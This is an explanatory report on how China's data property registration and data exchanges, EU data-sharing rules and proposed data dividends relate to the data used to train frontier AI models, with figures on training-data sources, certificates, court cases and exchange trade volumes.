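# State data exchanges, data property rights and data dividends: their effect on frontier AI training

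## What data frontier AI models are trained on, and what it means to own data

Developers build an artificial intelligence (AI) model by running huge amounts of text, images and other data through a computer program and adjusting the program until it predicts that data well. The data has become valuable enough that several governments now treat it as an economic asset that the state can help define, price, trade or tax. China has created rights in data and marketplaces for selling it. The European Union (EU) has written rules under which companies and public bodies share data they hold. Elsewhere, politicians and researchers have proposed that AI companies pay the public a dividend for the data used to build their products. How much this matters for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, depends first on where their developers get data today.

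### Pre-training and post-training

Training has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model works through trillions of tokens, the units of text that it reads and writes (a token is about three quarters of an English word). The model predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely. In this way the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal about how people argue. Pre-training works best with a large and varied body of text, and no single document matters much.

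Post-training uses far less data, most of it made for the purpose. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists three kinds for the Gemini 3 Pro family. Instruction-tuning data pairs requests with good answers. Reinforcement learning data consists of tasks that the model attempts, with a reward for success. Human-preference data records which of several answers a person liked best. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the international scientific assessment of the same name, capability improvements increasingly come from post-training.

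Some developers also change the mix of data partway through pre-training. The American company Arcee did so in three phases, moving from general web text toward code, mathematics and science (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026).

### Where the data comes from

The best evidence on the current mix of training data comes from summaries that EU law requires. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish a summary of its training content on an official template, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The table compares Google's summary with OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5. The entry on Anthropic's paid contractors comes from the company's own answers in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

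| Source of data | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawled web pages | Common Crawl, other public datasets, OpenAI's own crawler | Common Crawl, datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, Anthropic's own crawler | Public web documents, including pages that Google crawls |
| Licensed and private material | Partners' unpublished content, such as archives; private datasets from third parties | Commercially licensed data; private datasets from third parties; physical texts that Anthropic acquired | Private datasets on education, scientific reasoning and mathematics |
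| Users' activity | Use of products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs | Chats and coding sessions of users who allow it or send feedback | Chats with Gemini Apps and other product data |
| People paid to make data | Experienced professionals producing examples of office work | Labeling services and paid contractors (Stanford CRFM) | Datasets from Google's own workforce |
| Synthetic data | Output of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and specialized models | Output of language, vision and speech models, some of them unreleased | Output of Gemini 3 models and internal models |

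A crawler is a program that visits web pages and saves copies. Developers run their own crawlers and also download Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt. All three companies say they respect these instructions, though Anthropic adds "where appropriate". Synthetic data is generated by an AI model, often by rewriting human text or by producing worked exercises in subjects where good examples are scarce.

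OpenAI and Anthropic each report more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. Those are the top bands on the template, so the true figures could be many times higher. Neither company says how much of the total each source supplies. AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin that grades the summaries, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls, although the template calls for them. In a later tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, AIAL counted 80 published summaries and 46 models without one.

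Technical reports often give little detail about training data. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 models against 24 criteria on pre-training. Of these models, 27 can be downloaded but come without substantial access to their training data and code. None of the 27 had documentation that met the criterion on subject mix, and only five met the one on how the developer acquired its data. Disclosure has also declined in some cases. Meta named the data sources for its first Llama model and gave the proportion of each, but its later Llama reports contain no equivalent breakdown.

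The clearest picture of training data proportions therefore comes from open research models that trail the frontier. One is K2-V2, from the Institute of Foundation Models, which a university in Abu Dhabi set up. The paper *K2-V2* (2025) describes a pre-training run of about 12 trillion tokens. The largest part it describes is English web text, about 3.5 trillion words from 99 releases of Common Crawl. Another 950 billion words are questions and answers that a small model wrote from existing documents. At three quarters of a word per token, and assuming the model read everything once, web text makes up roughly two fifths of the run and synthetic questions and answers about a tenth. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic knows whether their proportions are similar.

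### Which sources are running short

Good human-written text is the training data in shortest supply. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the public stock at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. By August 2026, *The People’s Republic of Data* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, described the open web as already "largely exhausted" for frontier developers.

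That may be right, but public figures cannot confirm it. A training run the size of K2-V2's equals 4 percent of the 2024 estimate, and "more than 10 trillion" could mean 11 trillion or 200 trillion. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a later open model whose developers still found two more web crawls to add to the K2-V2 collection. The claim is more secure for text that is both good and easy to collect. *RePro* (2025), a paper on recycling discarded web text, reports that standard cleaning removes a large portion of what crawlers gather.

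Developers have turned to synthetic data partly for this reason. For Arcee's model, the company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. Rephrasing extends the supply of human writing but still depends on it. The K2-V2 team found synthetic data effective when it came from existing documents. *K2-Horizon* reports that synthetic data easily collapses into a few repetitive patterns at the scale of trillions of tokens. Mathematics and question-and-answer material helped small models quickly and then stopped helping, while ordinary web text helped more as models grew. Researchers also warn of "model collapse", the loss of ability that can follow when developers train indiscriminately on the output of other models.

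Expert work is scarce in a different way, because developers can always pay for more of it. *Feeding the machine*, which The Verge published in December 2025, gave rough industry estimates of over $10 billion in spending on training data that year, nearly all of it by about five companies. The recruiter Mercor supplies lawyers, doctors and researchers to write and grade model answers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese article relaying The Information's reading of a financial document, reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from makers of foundation models. About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors.

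Mercor's rival Handshake has reached nearly $1 billion a year in gross revenue from AI training (Hornstein and Weinberg, *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*). Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney to train models (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026). Chinese developers may also start buying this work, since Mercor plans an Asian office partly to win them as clients (Osawa, *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*).

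Another scarce category of training data, the records held inside firms and institutions, has barely reached the market. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission points to factory and operating data, paywalled databases, and readings from machines and sensors that are never put online. Developers cannot collect these records by crawling the web or hire experts to reconstruct them from memory, so access depends on whoever has the right to release them.

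### Why data is awkward to own

Data is non-rival, which means that many people can use it at once without using it up. OpenAI and Anthropic both train on Common Crawl, and neither has less of it because of the other. Two farmers cannot plant the same field, so the law has to settle who gets it, but the law can let everyone use the same data, so excluding people needs some other justification. The usual one is that collecting and cleaning data costs money, and few will pay for it if competitors can take the result for free.

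Sharing data does, however, erode the commercial advantage it gives. A dataset that every developer holds gives none of them an edge, which is why the commission calls public text a commodity. A firm can therefore have a sound business reason to withhold data even if the release itself would cost nothing.

Data is also easy to copy, so anyone who buys a file could resell it. The seller must rely on a contract and on being able to detect a breach, which is hard once the file is part of a training run of trillions of tokens whose contents the developer does not publish.

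Data is also hard to price, for a reason the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth without seeing it, but no longer needs to pay once they have seen it. Training data is even harder to price, because careful inspection may not reveal its value. The developers of K2-Horizon chose their mix by training small models on different data, fitting curves to the results and predicting how a full-sized model would score. The data that helps a small model most is not the data that helps a large one most, so a trial on a small sample can mislead. The same dataset can also be worth very different amounts to buyers with different models.

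Sellers can partly solve the problem by showing a sample, building a reputation, having a third party vouch for the data, or letting the buyer run calculations on it without taking a copy. Commissioned work avoids much of the problem, because the buyer specifies the data in advance and checks it as it arrives. That probably helps explain why developers buy so much commissioned data, while the trade in existing company records has developed more slowly.

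Finally, a rule that gives people control over their data has to specify which person controls a record, because one record often concerns several people. In 2025, the discussion site Reddit sued Anthropic over the alleged scraping of users' comments to train its models. Such a comment involves its writer, the company that stores it, and perhaps a third person the writer is complaining about. Similarly, a user can agree to let a company train on a private chat about their divorce when their spouse has not agreed. Anthropic acknowledges in its notice on model training that its services may incidentally process personal data about people who are not registered users.

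### Four kinds of claim

In most countries nobody owns a bare fact. Copyright protects the way a writer expresses it, trade-secret law protects a firm that keeps it confidential, and privacy law gives people some control over information about themselves. People make mistakes about data ownership when they confuse four claims that different people can hold over the same record.

Full ownership of data is the power to exclude everyone else from it and to sell it outright. A right to use is narrower, letting a company do certain things with data, such as train a model, but not resell the data or exclude other users. A right of access lets someone obtain data that another party holds, but does not settle what they may do with it. A claim to a share of revenue entitles the holder to money but gives no control over the data.

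If the writer of a forum comment owned it, they could refuse to let any developer train on it. A right to use the comment would let them republish it but would not stop the forum from licensing it to an AI company. A right of access would let them get a copy from the forum. A share of revenue would bring them a payment, very likely a tiny one, whether or not they approved of the training.

Frontier developers rarely need full ownership of their training data. They train on users' chats and partners' archives with permission granted through terms of service or a contract. They often have no agreement covering crawled pages, and rely instead on copyright exceptions and on site owners not objecting. They are most likely to get nearly full ownership of work they commission from experts, because a contract can transfer the rights when the expert is paid.

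### Three government arrangements

Each of the three government arrangements deals mainly with one of these claims, and so far each is outside the data supply described above. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google name no government-backed data marketplace or sharing scheme in their summaries, but they don't name their private suppliers either.

China settles who may sell data by separating the rights to hold it, to process and use it, and to sell products made from it, so a company can trade in data without proving that it owns it outright. Data exchanges list, check and sell the resulting products. Local governments usually found or back these marketplaces. The commission judges that China is targeting company and machine records that crawlers cannot reach. If so, the policy would be relevant to AI even if little of what the exchanges sell is used to train frontier models today.

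The EU has concentrated on access to data. Some holders are legally required to share their data, while others can choose to join a data space, where data stays with its holders and participants share it using common rules and software. Because nobody has to sell a copy, this approach could ease the problems of copying and inspection. It is much less clear whether it suits pre-training, where a developer wants trillions of tokens in one place.

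Under data dividend proposals, companies that profit from people's data would fund a payment to the public, in cash or in services. A dividend need not give anyone the power to withhold data, and paying everybody the same amount avoids having to work out how much each person's record was worth. A government would still have to decide which companies owe money and how to measure what they owe, and the summaries that developers now publish would help little with either decision.

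## How China divides and registers rights in data

China's leaders decided to treat data as an economic input several years before AI developers began to run short of good text. The government described data as a "basic strategic resource" in its five-year plan of March 2016. In 2019 the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) added data to its list of factors of production, the inputs an economy uses to make goods and services. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission dates the formal change to April 2020, when the Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines on how markets should allocate five main factors: land, labor, capital, technology and data.

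It was unclear who had the right to sell data in China. In December 2022 the country's leaders responded with 20 policy measures, which lawyers and officials call the Data Twenty Measures. The full text, *Opinions of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council* (2022), covers property rights, trading, the distribution of income, and security. The property measures call for officials to "explore" separating the rights to hold, use and sell data. The document is a statement of policy, so it did not by itself give anyone a right that a court had to enforce.

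The National Data Administration, which the government set up in October 2023, took until 2026 to turn the idea into a national procedure for registering these rights. It published draft guidelines for comment on April 3, according to China IP Law Update's *China's National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration* (2026). It formally issued the final trial version on July 1, according to the newspaper Legal Daily's (法治日报) *国家数据产权登记服务系统上线试运行* (2026), and released the text to the public on July 4, according to the trade association USITO's *NDA released the Guidelines for Data Property Rights Registration (Trial)*. Huang, Fan and Song, who study data rights at Zhejiang University, instead date the trial guidelines to April 2026, when the draft was published.

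### What each right covers

The final guidelines, 国家数据局's *数据产权登记工作指引（试行）* (2026), give the most exact definitions of these rights so far. The right to hold covers lawfully obtained data, whether the holder stores it or has another party store it. The right to process and use lets the holder combine, analyze or otherwise work on data to run a business better or make new data. The right to sell, literally the right to "operate" data, lets the holder supply it to others, with or without charge. The holder may transfer or license the data, invest it in a company or pledge it as security.

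The right to sell has broadened since 2022, when the Data Twenty Measures applied it to data products and urged officials to treat trade in raw data "prudently". The 2026 definition covers supplying data in general, so a company can in principle register a right to sell records it has barely processed.

Suppose a private hospital has ten years of scans and doctors' notes. It produced the records in the course of its own work, so it can register all three rights if it complied with the law on personal information. It then pays a firm to remove patients' names, correct dates and put the files into one format. Unless a contract or statute provides otherwise, the firm gets no rights over the original, intermediate or finished files. A labeling company that a developer hires to prepare training data is in the same position.

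The firm can register more rights if the hospital grants it a right to use the records and the firm makes a new dataset from them, such as scans paired with diagnoses and written explanations. Under the guidelines, this may count as "derived data". If the contract does not settle who gets the new dataset, the registrar asks whether it differs substantially from the original and is worth significantly more. If so, the firm can register all three rights over it.

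The firm could then license a broker to sell the finished dataset. The broker would have a right to sell the data but perhaps not to process it further, while the firm kept its own rights and the hospital kept its rights in the original records. If the firm instead transferred its right to sell entirely, the two parties would register the transfer and the registrar would amend the firm's certificate.

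Patients are in a weaker position than the hospital. The Data Twenty Measures promise the people and firms whose activity generates data a right to obtain, copy and transfer it. This gives patients access to their data but no share of the hospital's income. However, individuals can register rights over data they lawfully obtained, so a patient with a copy of their own file could apparently register the same three rights as the hospital.

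The rules for public hospitals are less clear. The Data Twenty Measures class data from public services as public data, and encourage giving outsiders products or the results of calculations without moving the raw records. The guidelines bar government bodies from registering the data they collect and generally allow water, power and transport companies to register theirs, but hospitals are in neither group. A company that the government authorizes to develop public data can register the resulting products, but must first enter them on a separate platform for public data.

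### Why the policy names no owner

The patient, the hospital and the company that runs the scanner each have a plausible claim to own a medical record. Naming one as the owner would shut out the others, and joint ownership would force every buyer to negotiate with all three. The three rights let officials avoid deciding who owns the record, because they are independent of one another and several parties can have the same right over the same data.

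Officials also present registration as an answer to distrust between buyers and sellers. In *一张数据凭证，背后有何资产红利？*, 高 (2026) reports the National Data Administration's explanation that suppliers fear others will misuse data once they share it, while buyers fear liability for illegally collected data. A buyer worried about liability mainly needs to know that the seller may lawfully supply the data, which is a narrower question than who owns it.

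The disadvantage is that competitors may hold the same right, so it does not keep them out. To protect a valuable dataset, a company still has to rely on secrecy, contracts and the courts. Companies can also still block each other in some cases. If several merge their data without agreeing terms, each may register the rights to hold and use the merged data, but none may register a right to sell it without the others' consent.

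Rights in data in China are comparable to leases of urban land. The state owns the land in Chinese cities and grants developers the right to use a plot for a fixed term, up to 70 years for housing. A developer can sell or mortgage that right without owning the land. Companies can license or pledge their rights in data on similar terms.

Data rights resemble land-use rights in few other ways. The state owns the land, grants the right to use it, sets the length of that right and takes the payment. It does not claim to own a private hospital's records, so the hospital's rights come from having lawfully produced or obtained them. A data registration generally lasts no more than five years, but that limit applies only to the registration, which the holder can renew. Data rights are also not exclusive in the way a lease is. *一纸凭证何以激活“一池春水”* (2026), a commentary in the party's newspaper, People's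 Daily, notes the same difference between data and land.

The comparison fits government data better, because a public authority chooses an operator for that data and decides what the operator may do. The authority could still authorize a second operator for the same data.

### Three registration systems

Three government bodies now run separate schemes for recording data. The table shows the main differences, based on Huang and colleagues and the July guidelines.

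| | Data intellectual property | Data property rights | Accounting recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | China National Intellectual Property Administration, through local offices | National Data Administration, through registrars that it approves | Ministry of Finance |
| What qualifies | Processed datasets | Raw data, processed data, and data products and services | Data that a company can record as an asset |
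| What the checks cover | In Zhejiang province: lawful collection, processing by algorithm, practical value and intellectual effort | Accurate description, lawful source and clear rights | Whether the data meets accounting rules |
| What the holder gets | A certificate that serves as evidence of lawful origin and control | A certificate that serves as evidence of which rights the holder has | An entry on the balance sheet |

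The intellectual property scheme is the oldest. It began as a pilot in November 2022 and now covers 17 provinces and cities. Zhejiang does not register data that an applicant has merely gathered, so the hospital could not register its raw scans there, but the firm could probably register the annotated set. The requirement of intellectual effort resembles copyright law's originality requirement, but the certificate does not create a copyright.

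The property rights scheme accepts raw data, and a single registration is meant to be valid nationwide. The agency has approved three registrars, the data exchanges in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Applicants submit a sample and a description of the data, with evidence of its source and of their rights to it. The registrar has ten working days to decide, not counting a five-day public notice during which anyone may object. It must refuse data with an unlawful source or an unresolved dispute over rights. Once data is registered, exchanges and similar intermediaries should accept the certificate and not charge for a second review.

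None of these checks covers data quality. The guidelines treat assessing quality and value as a separate service that registrars may coordinate with registration. A certificate might therefore reassure a developer that a dataset is lawful to train on, but not that it would improve a model.

The provision on crawled data may be the most important one for AI developers. A company that collects public data with automated programs can register the rights to hold and use it if its crawler did not break into a network, disrupt a service, defeat effective technical protections or harm others' lawful interests. It can register a right to sell a product made from that data only if the product does not substantially replace the source's own product. A cleaned collection of web pages could qualify for the rights to hold and use, which a developer needs for its own training.

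It is uncertain how registrars will apply this provision. People's Daily (人民日报) reported in *全国统一的数据产权登记制度正式实施 数据流通交易“有证可依”* (2026) that detailed standards for crawled and derived data still need work, and that reviewers who understand both data and law are scarce. A certificate would not settle a copyright claim. The guidelines are still a policy document, as 黄 and 陈邹 pointed out in the newspaper editorial *产权登记全国统一，充分释放数据要素价值* (2026), which called for legislation on the certificate's force as evidence.

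Using exchanges as registrars also creates a possible conflict of interest, because they make money from trade in data and now certify data that could be traded on their own platforms. The guidelines prohibit registrars from registering their own data with themselves and from compromising their impartiality. The agency can remove a registrar that knowingly approves ineligible data. These rules are too new for anyone to know how well they work.

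Officials want the national scheme to replace a confusing mixture of local ones. In *热点回应丨数据也可申请全国通用“身份证”了* (刘, 2026), Luan Jie, who heads policy and planning at the National Data Administration, said that several kinds of registration had existed side by side, with different standards and little mutual recognition. *面向全国一体化数据市场的登记模式探索* (王 and 曾, 2026) reports that some localities had combined property and intellectual property registration, while others kept a separate system for property. The new guidelines do not fully solve this, because the intellectual property scheme continues alongside them, and Huang and colleagues note that the relationship between the two is still unclear.

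Since 2024, Ministry of Finance rules have let companies record some data as an asset, and a certificate from either of the other schemes can support the entry. The entry does not settle who holds which rights in the data.

### How many certificates exist

By the end of 2025, the pilot regions had received more than 100,000 applications for data intellectual property registration and issued over 48,000 certificates, according to Huang and colleagues. Zhejiang dominates these totals, with more than 31,000 certificates issued from over 80,000 applications by April 2026. Shanghai had issued only 1,097 certificates from 1,518 applications by the end of February, according to the Shanghai Intellectual Property Administration's *Shanghai's data product IP registrations surpass 1,000* (2026). The national count therefore reflects Zhejiang's enthusiasm for registration more than demand across China.

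The sums of money linked to these certificates are harder to trust. The national figure is more than RMB 15 billion (about $2.2 billion) in financing and licensing by the end of 2025. Zhejiang reports more than RMB 14.5 billion in transactions, licensing and financing by April 2026, and Shanghai reports RMB 4.8 billion from licensing by the end of February. Together these are well over the national total, probably because the offices count different things, although several billion could have been added within a few months. The figures also do not show that certificates caused the deals. Datasets that already sell well are good candidates for registration, and a survey of Zhejiang registrants suggests that most use their data mainly in their own products.

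Registration of data property rights has barely begun. By February 2026, Xiamen, a city in Fujian province, had issued 83 certificates. Its pilot had also supported sales of nearly 200 data products worth a little over RMB 10 million, or roughly RMB 50,000 each. The Hangzhou Data Exchange had issued more than 300 certificates by April. The national system went live on September 11, 2026 with 56 certificates on public display, and 高's November 20 article still gave that figure. These counts add up to about 440, or 1 percent of the intellectual property total, although they leave out pilots in some other cities.

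Neither Xiamen nor Hangzhou has an approved national registrar, so companies with certificates from those cities' pilots would have to apply again, possibly through a shorter procedure. The early national certificates cover data such as Shenzhen Airlines' aircraft maintenance records and a Shanghai film college's teaching materials. There is no sign yet that anyone has used this data to train a frontier model.

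At least some sellers of training data see a use for certificates. Lin Yuchu runs Shenyi Technology, which supplies multilingual text and speech for products such as a translating ring. He told 人民日报 that without authoritative proof of rights, buyers worry about whether the data came from a lawful source. One supplier's view in the party newspaper is weak evidence of demand, but he describes the problem the scheme is meant to solve.

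### How courts have used the certificates

Two disputes show how much weight courts give an intellectual property certificate. DataTang, a Beijing company, had registered a collection of 1,505 hours of recorded speech, of the kind developers use to train speech recognition. Yinmu, a Shanghai company, copied about 200 hours of it and put them on its website to attract users. The Beijing Internet Court first decided the case under trade secret rules. On appeal, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court found that those rules could not apply because the 200 hours were already public under a Creative Commons license that permitted only non-commercial use.

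The appeal court still ruled for DataTang. It held that Yinmu had broken the license and exploited a competitor's resources for its own benefit, which was unfair competition under the general clause of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, and it upheld damages of RMB 100,000 (about $14,000). The court accepted the certificate as initial evidence that DataTang had a legitimate interest in the recordings and had collected them lawfully. Wu (2024), in *Data Intellectual Property Registration and Remedies*, regards this as the first ruling to clarify what a certificate proves. Wu also draws from it an order in which courts consider legal bases, starting with copyright for a public dataset whose selection and arrangement are original.

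Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, won far more. The case centered on a data-scraping plugin and the systematic extraction and sale of business analytics from Business Advisor, Alibaba's service for merchants, according to MLex's *Taobao, Tmall win landmark China case with $4.1 million judgment* (2025). The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court ordered the defendants to stop and pay RMB 30 million, the full amount that Taobao and its sister companies claimed. The sum included punitive damages because the court found the misconduct deliberate and serious. The court based liability on trade secrets and unfair competition, and treated the certificate as important evidence that the plaintiffs held the data lawfully.

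Neither court recognized a new property right in data, and the certificates may not have decided either case. Chinese courts protected such products before certificates existed. In a case filed in 2017, the Hangzhou Internet Court found that an e-commerce platform had a lawful property interest in analytics derived from its users' browsing and purchases, according to the law firm Han Kun's *谁的大数据？*. A certificate probably saves a plaintiff time and expense in proving where its data came from, though two rulings are too few to measure the saving.

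*Interpretation of the "Data Clause" of the Anti-Unfair Competition Act* (Feng, Deng and Xue, 2026) describes a provision on data that legislators added to the law in 2025. A future plaintiff in DataTang's position may be able to sue under it instead of the general clause, but would still have to discover the copying, which is harder inside a training run than on a public website like Yinmu's.

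## How China's data exchanges work and how much is traded on them

A certificate can show that a company may sell its data, but the company still has to find a buyer, agree on a price and deliver the data without losing control of it. China's local governments set up data exchanges to make this easier. The exchanges now list thousands of products, but most data traded in China is still traded through private contracts.

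### How a sale works

*中国のビッグデータ利活用に関する動向* (2026), by the Japanese trade promotion agency JETRO, describes a sale on the Shanghai Data Exchange. The Bank of Shanghai wanted to lend to truck drivers and small delivery firms that had little collateral or credit history. A credit-data company, Jinrun (金润征信), had permission from the transport authorities to use highway toll records, which show a truck's type, route, load and tolls. Jinrun turned these records into risk measures and listed the product on the exchange. The bank bought it to screen applicants for fraud and to monitor borrowers after lending.

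Rules differ between exchanges, but a seller like Jinrun usually starts by registering. The Data Security Law requires the exchange to check both sides' identities and ask the seller where the data came from. Buyers typically need a registered company and a named legal representative.

The exchange then reviews the product. The seller submits a sample, proof of the data's source and evidence that it collected the data lawfully. The law scholars Hou and Shi (2026) compared local rules in *数据交易所的双重属性及规则建构* and found that the depth of review varies by place. In Shandong province, the review covers the data's source, its quality and whether people authorized the use of their personal information. The Shanghai exchange checks only the form of the documents and leaves the substance to outside firms. The Guiyang exchange limits its substantive review to how the seller processed the data. Shenzhen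 has tried to make reviews more uniform with a local standard, the Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's *Data transactions compliance assessment specification* (2024).

If the product passes, the exchange issues a listing certificate and publishes a description. Buyers can browse the listings or post a request for data they need.

The buyer and seller then negotiate a price, usually with few comparable sales to guide them. JETRO calls price-setting on the exchanges opaque. *Better Governance to Unleash the Value of Data* (He and Arcesati, 2023) reports that the central government and some exchanges were jointly testing a pricing method in 2023.

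Data buyers and sellers can base their contract with an intermediary on an official model contract for data intermediary services, which the National Data Administration and the market regulator published in July 2025. Its use is optional, and the parties can change its terms. Under its instructions, both sides should still check each other carefully before they trade, even when they use an intermediary.

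A seller may send the buyer a full copy of the data as a file, or provide a query interface that the buyer's software uses to look up specific information, such as how often a particular truck travelled last month. The seller may also let the buyer run calculations on the data in a controlled environment and take away only the results. JETRO lists the compulsory use of such privacy-preserving technology as a feature of exchange trade, although several exchanges also sell plain datasets.

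The form of delivery affects whether an AI developer can use the data for training. A query interface suits a lender checking one truck, but it is nearly useless for pre-training, which requires access to the records themselves. A controlled environment could work for post-training on a hospital's records if the developer is willing to bring its model to the data.

Finally, the buyer pays through the exchange. Beijing's exchange currently waives its joining fee but charges for supporting the transaction, advising on matches and delivering the data. Hubei province and Inner Mongolia require exchanges to keep records of every step from registration to delivery for at least 20 years, and regulators can inspect these records.

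### From empty shells to more than 60 exchanges

Chinese data trading platforms first appeared in 2014, and Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province, opened the first data exchange in 2015. Dozens of platforms followed. He and Arcesati describe these early projects as "empty shells" that few companies wanted to use. The exchanges had no settled rules for buying and selling data, and sellers could not easily show that they had the right to sell it.

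China relaunched its data exchanges in 2021, when Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen founded new ones with closer government guidance and the backing of the new Data Security Law. Besides introducing buyers to sellers, these exchanges supervised transactions and brought in outside firms to check products, certify participants and offer legal advice. In May 2024, 24 exchanges agreed to align their naming conventions, trading procedures and security measures.

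The number of exchanges grew faster than their business. Hou and Shi count more than 60 at the start of 2025, while JETRO counts about 50. Many announced a first deal and then published little else. China has no national license for data exchanges, so provincial governments approve them, which probably encouraged cities to open their own. In February 2026, the central government adopted a policy of strictly controlling the number of exchanges and merging some when the time is right.

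### The other institutions, and the 2026 guidelines

Officials have also become more modest about what an exchange can do. The National Data Administration's *National Data Work Conference Calls for Accelerated Cultivation* (2026) reports on a meeting in late December 2025 that divided the institutions that move data into three types. Exchanges match supply with demand, write trading rules and help companies comply with the law. Platform companies, such as cloud providers and operators of industrial internet systems, help firms in an industry share data, mostly to work together and only sometimes for money. Data service providers make products out of data. They include labeling companies and a firm that collects commodity prices and sells price indices and industry reports.

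The Data Twenty Measures called for exchanges to be separate from data dealers, as stock exchanges are from stockbrokers, but Hou and Shi find that exchanges have expanded into services that dealers also sell. China bars futures exchanges from trading futures themselves, but has no equivalent rule for data exchanges. A dealer may therefore compete with the exchange that reviews its products.

On February 7, 2026, the National Data Administration and three other agencies issued guidelines for all three types of data institution. Trade in AI datasets is a priority, according to *China to boost AI-focused data trading* (Cheng, 2026). The guidelines encourage these institutions to build such datasets with leading companies and to work with AI firms on processing data and training models.

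The guidelines also support trades without money. A company can supply data in return for services, orders, models or "application scenarios" (real settings in which to use a product). A factory could give an AI company its machine records and receive a model that predicts breakdowns. A port could let a robotics firm test its machines on the docks in exchange for the data they collect. The guidelines also encourage companies to explore investing data in a business as capital.

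Bartering models for data could suit AI developers well. A developer can usually provide a model more cheaply than its customer could build one, and the customer does not have to put a cash price on its records. Both sides still have to judge whether the trade is worthwhile, and statisticians will find it harder to value trades that have no price.

### How much the exchanges trade

The table combines figures that JETRO and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission collected for the four best-known exchanges. Cumulative figures cover all trade since the exchange opened.

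| Exchange | Opened | Annual trade, 2023 | Cumulative trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiyang | 2015 | RMB 2 billion | RMB 4.9 billion by August 2024 |
| Shenzhen | Late 2021 | RMB 5 billion | RMB 8.4 billion by March 2024 |
| Shanghai | 2021 | RMB 1.1 billion | RMB 2.5 billion by June 2024 |
| Beijing | 2021 | RMB 2 billion | RMB 4.5 billion by June 2024 |

The four together traded about RMB 10 billion ($1.5 billion) in 2023, half of it in Shenzhen. The Shanghai figure fits a November 2023 report, *China's Data Trading Market Size Reached USD12.3 Billion Last Year, Report Shows* (Jin, 2023), which put the exchange's monthly turnover at just over RMB 100 million.

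The figures for Beijing are harder to interpret. The Beijing government's *Beijing International Data Exchange Records Nearly CNY 10 Billion in Registered Transactions* (2025) gives a cumulative total of nearly RMB 10 billion by the end of 2024. If both totals are right, the exchange added about RMB 5.5 billion in six months, after trading RMB 2 billion in all of 2023. Business may have surged, or the exchange may have counted deals it did not arrange, since the headline refers to "registered transactions".

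### Do exchanges really handle a fifth of the trade?

According to the commission, the share of data transactions made through exchanges or registered with them rose from under 5 percent in 2021 to around 20 percent in 2024. The same report values China's data market at more than RMB 200 billion a year, but says the largest exchanges each trade only a few billion. That is about 2 percent of the market each, so it would take many exchanges of that size to reach 20 percent.

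The official estimate of the market is somewhat lower, at more than RMB 160 billion in 2024. Trade grew by more than 30 percent that year, and trade on exchanges doubled, according to Tang (2025), in *2024年全国数据市场交易规模超1600亿元*. If the four large exchanges also doubled their trade, they reached about RMB 20 billion. That is roughly an eighth of the market, whereas a fifth would be RMB 32 billion.

The other RMB 12 billion would have to come from smaller exchanges. The commission lists figures for 12 of them, including those in Guangzhou, Fujian, Zhengzhou and Hangzhou. Together they report about RMB 20 billion in trades since they opened, with one exchange's figure running to the end of 2025. They would have had to do more than half of that business in 2024 alone, which is possible in a market that doubles each year but seems unlikely.

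Registered deals could account for part of the gap. Two companies can agree on a sale privately and then report it to an exchange, which can give them an official record of the sale. The exchange adds the sale's value to its total even if it did nothing to bring the companies together. The commission warns that exchange totals may include such deals, and that sources often fail to specify whether a figure is annual or cumulative.

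It is also unclear whether the 20 percent refers to the number of transactions or their value. If it refers to the number, many small sales could produce that share without much money passing through the exchanges.

Exchanges therefore probably handled or recorded between a tenth and a fifth of data trade by value in 2024. The rest took place off exchanges, and that share is larger if registered deals count as off-exchange trade. These figures are rough because the size of the whole market is also an estimate. One state-backed research center forecast growth from RMB 81.5 billion in 2021 to RMB 198.9 billion in 2025, or about 25 percent a year. A report co-published by the Shanghai Data Exchange, which has an interest in a large market, projected 46.5 percent a year over the same period, according to CTILS's *A Preliminary Discussion on International Rules for Data Trade* (2025). The National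 Data Administration said in December 2025 that it was still working out how to measure the trade.

China's "data industry" reached RMB 6.78 trillion in 2025, according to Yin and Liu (2026), *Data emerging as accelerator of AI, innovation, report says*. That is about 40 times the official estimate of data trade in 2024, but the figure includes software and AI applications, so it doesn't measure how much data companies buy and sell.

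### Why companies trade elsewhere

JETRO cites a national survey in which 66 percent of industry-leading companies bought data in 2024. They mostly bought it outside the exchanges, so weak demand does not explain the exchanges' low volumes.

One reason is that datasets on local exchanges are often duplicative and low in quality, according to the commission. This discourages buyers, and without buyers the owners of better data have little reason to list it.

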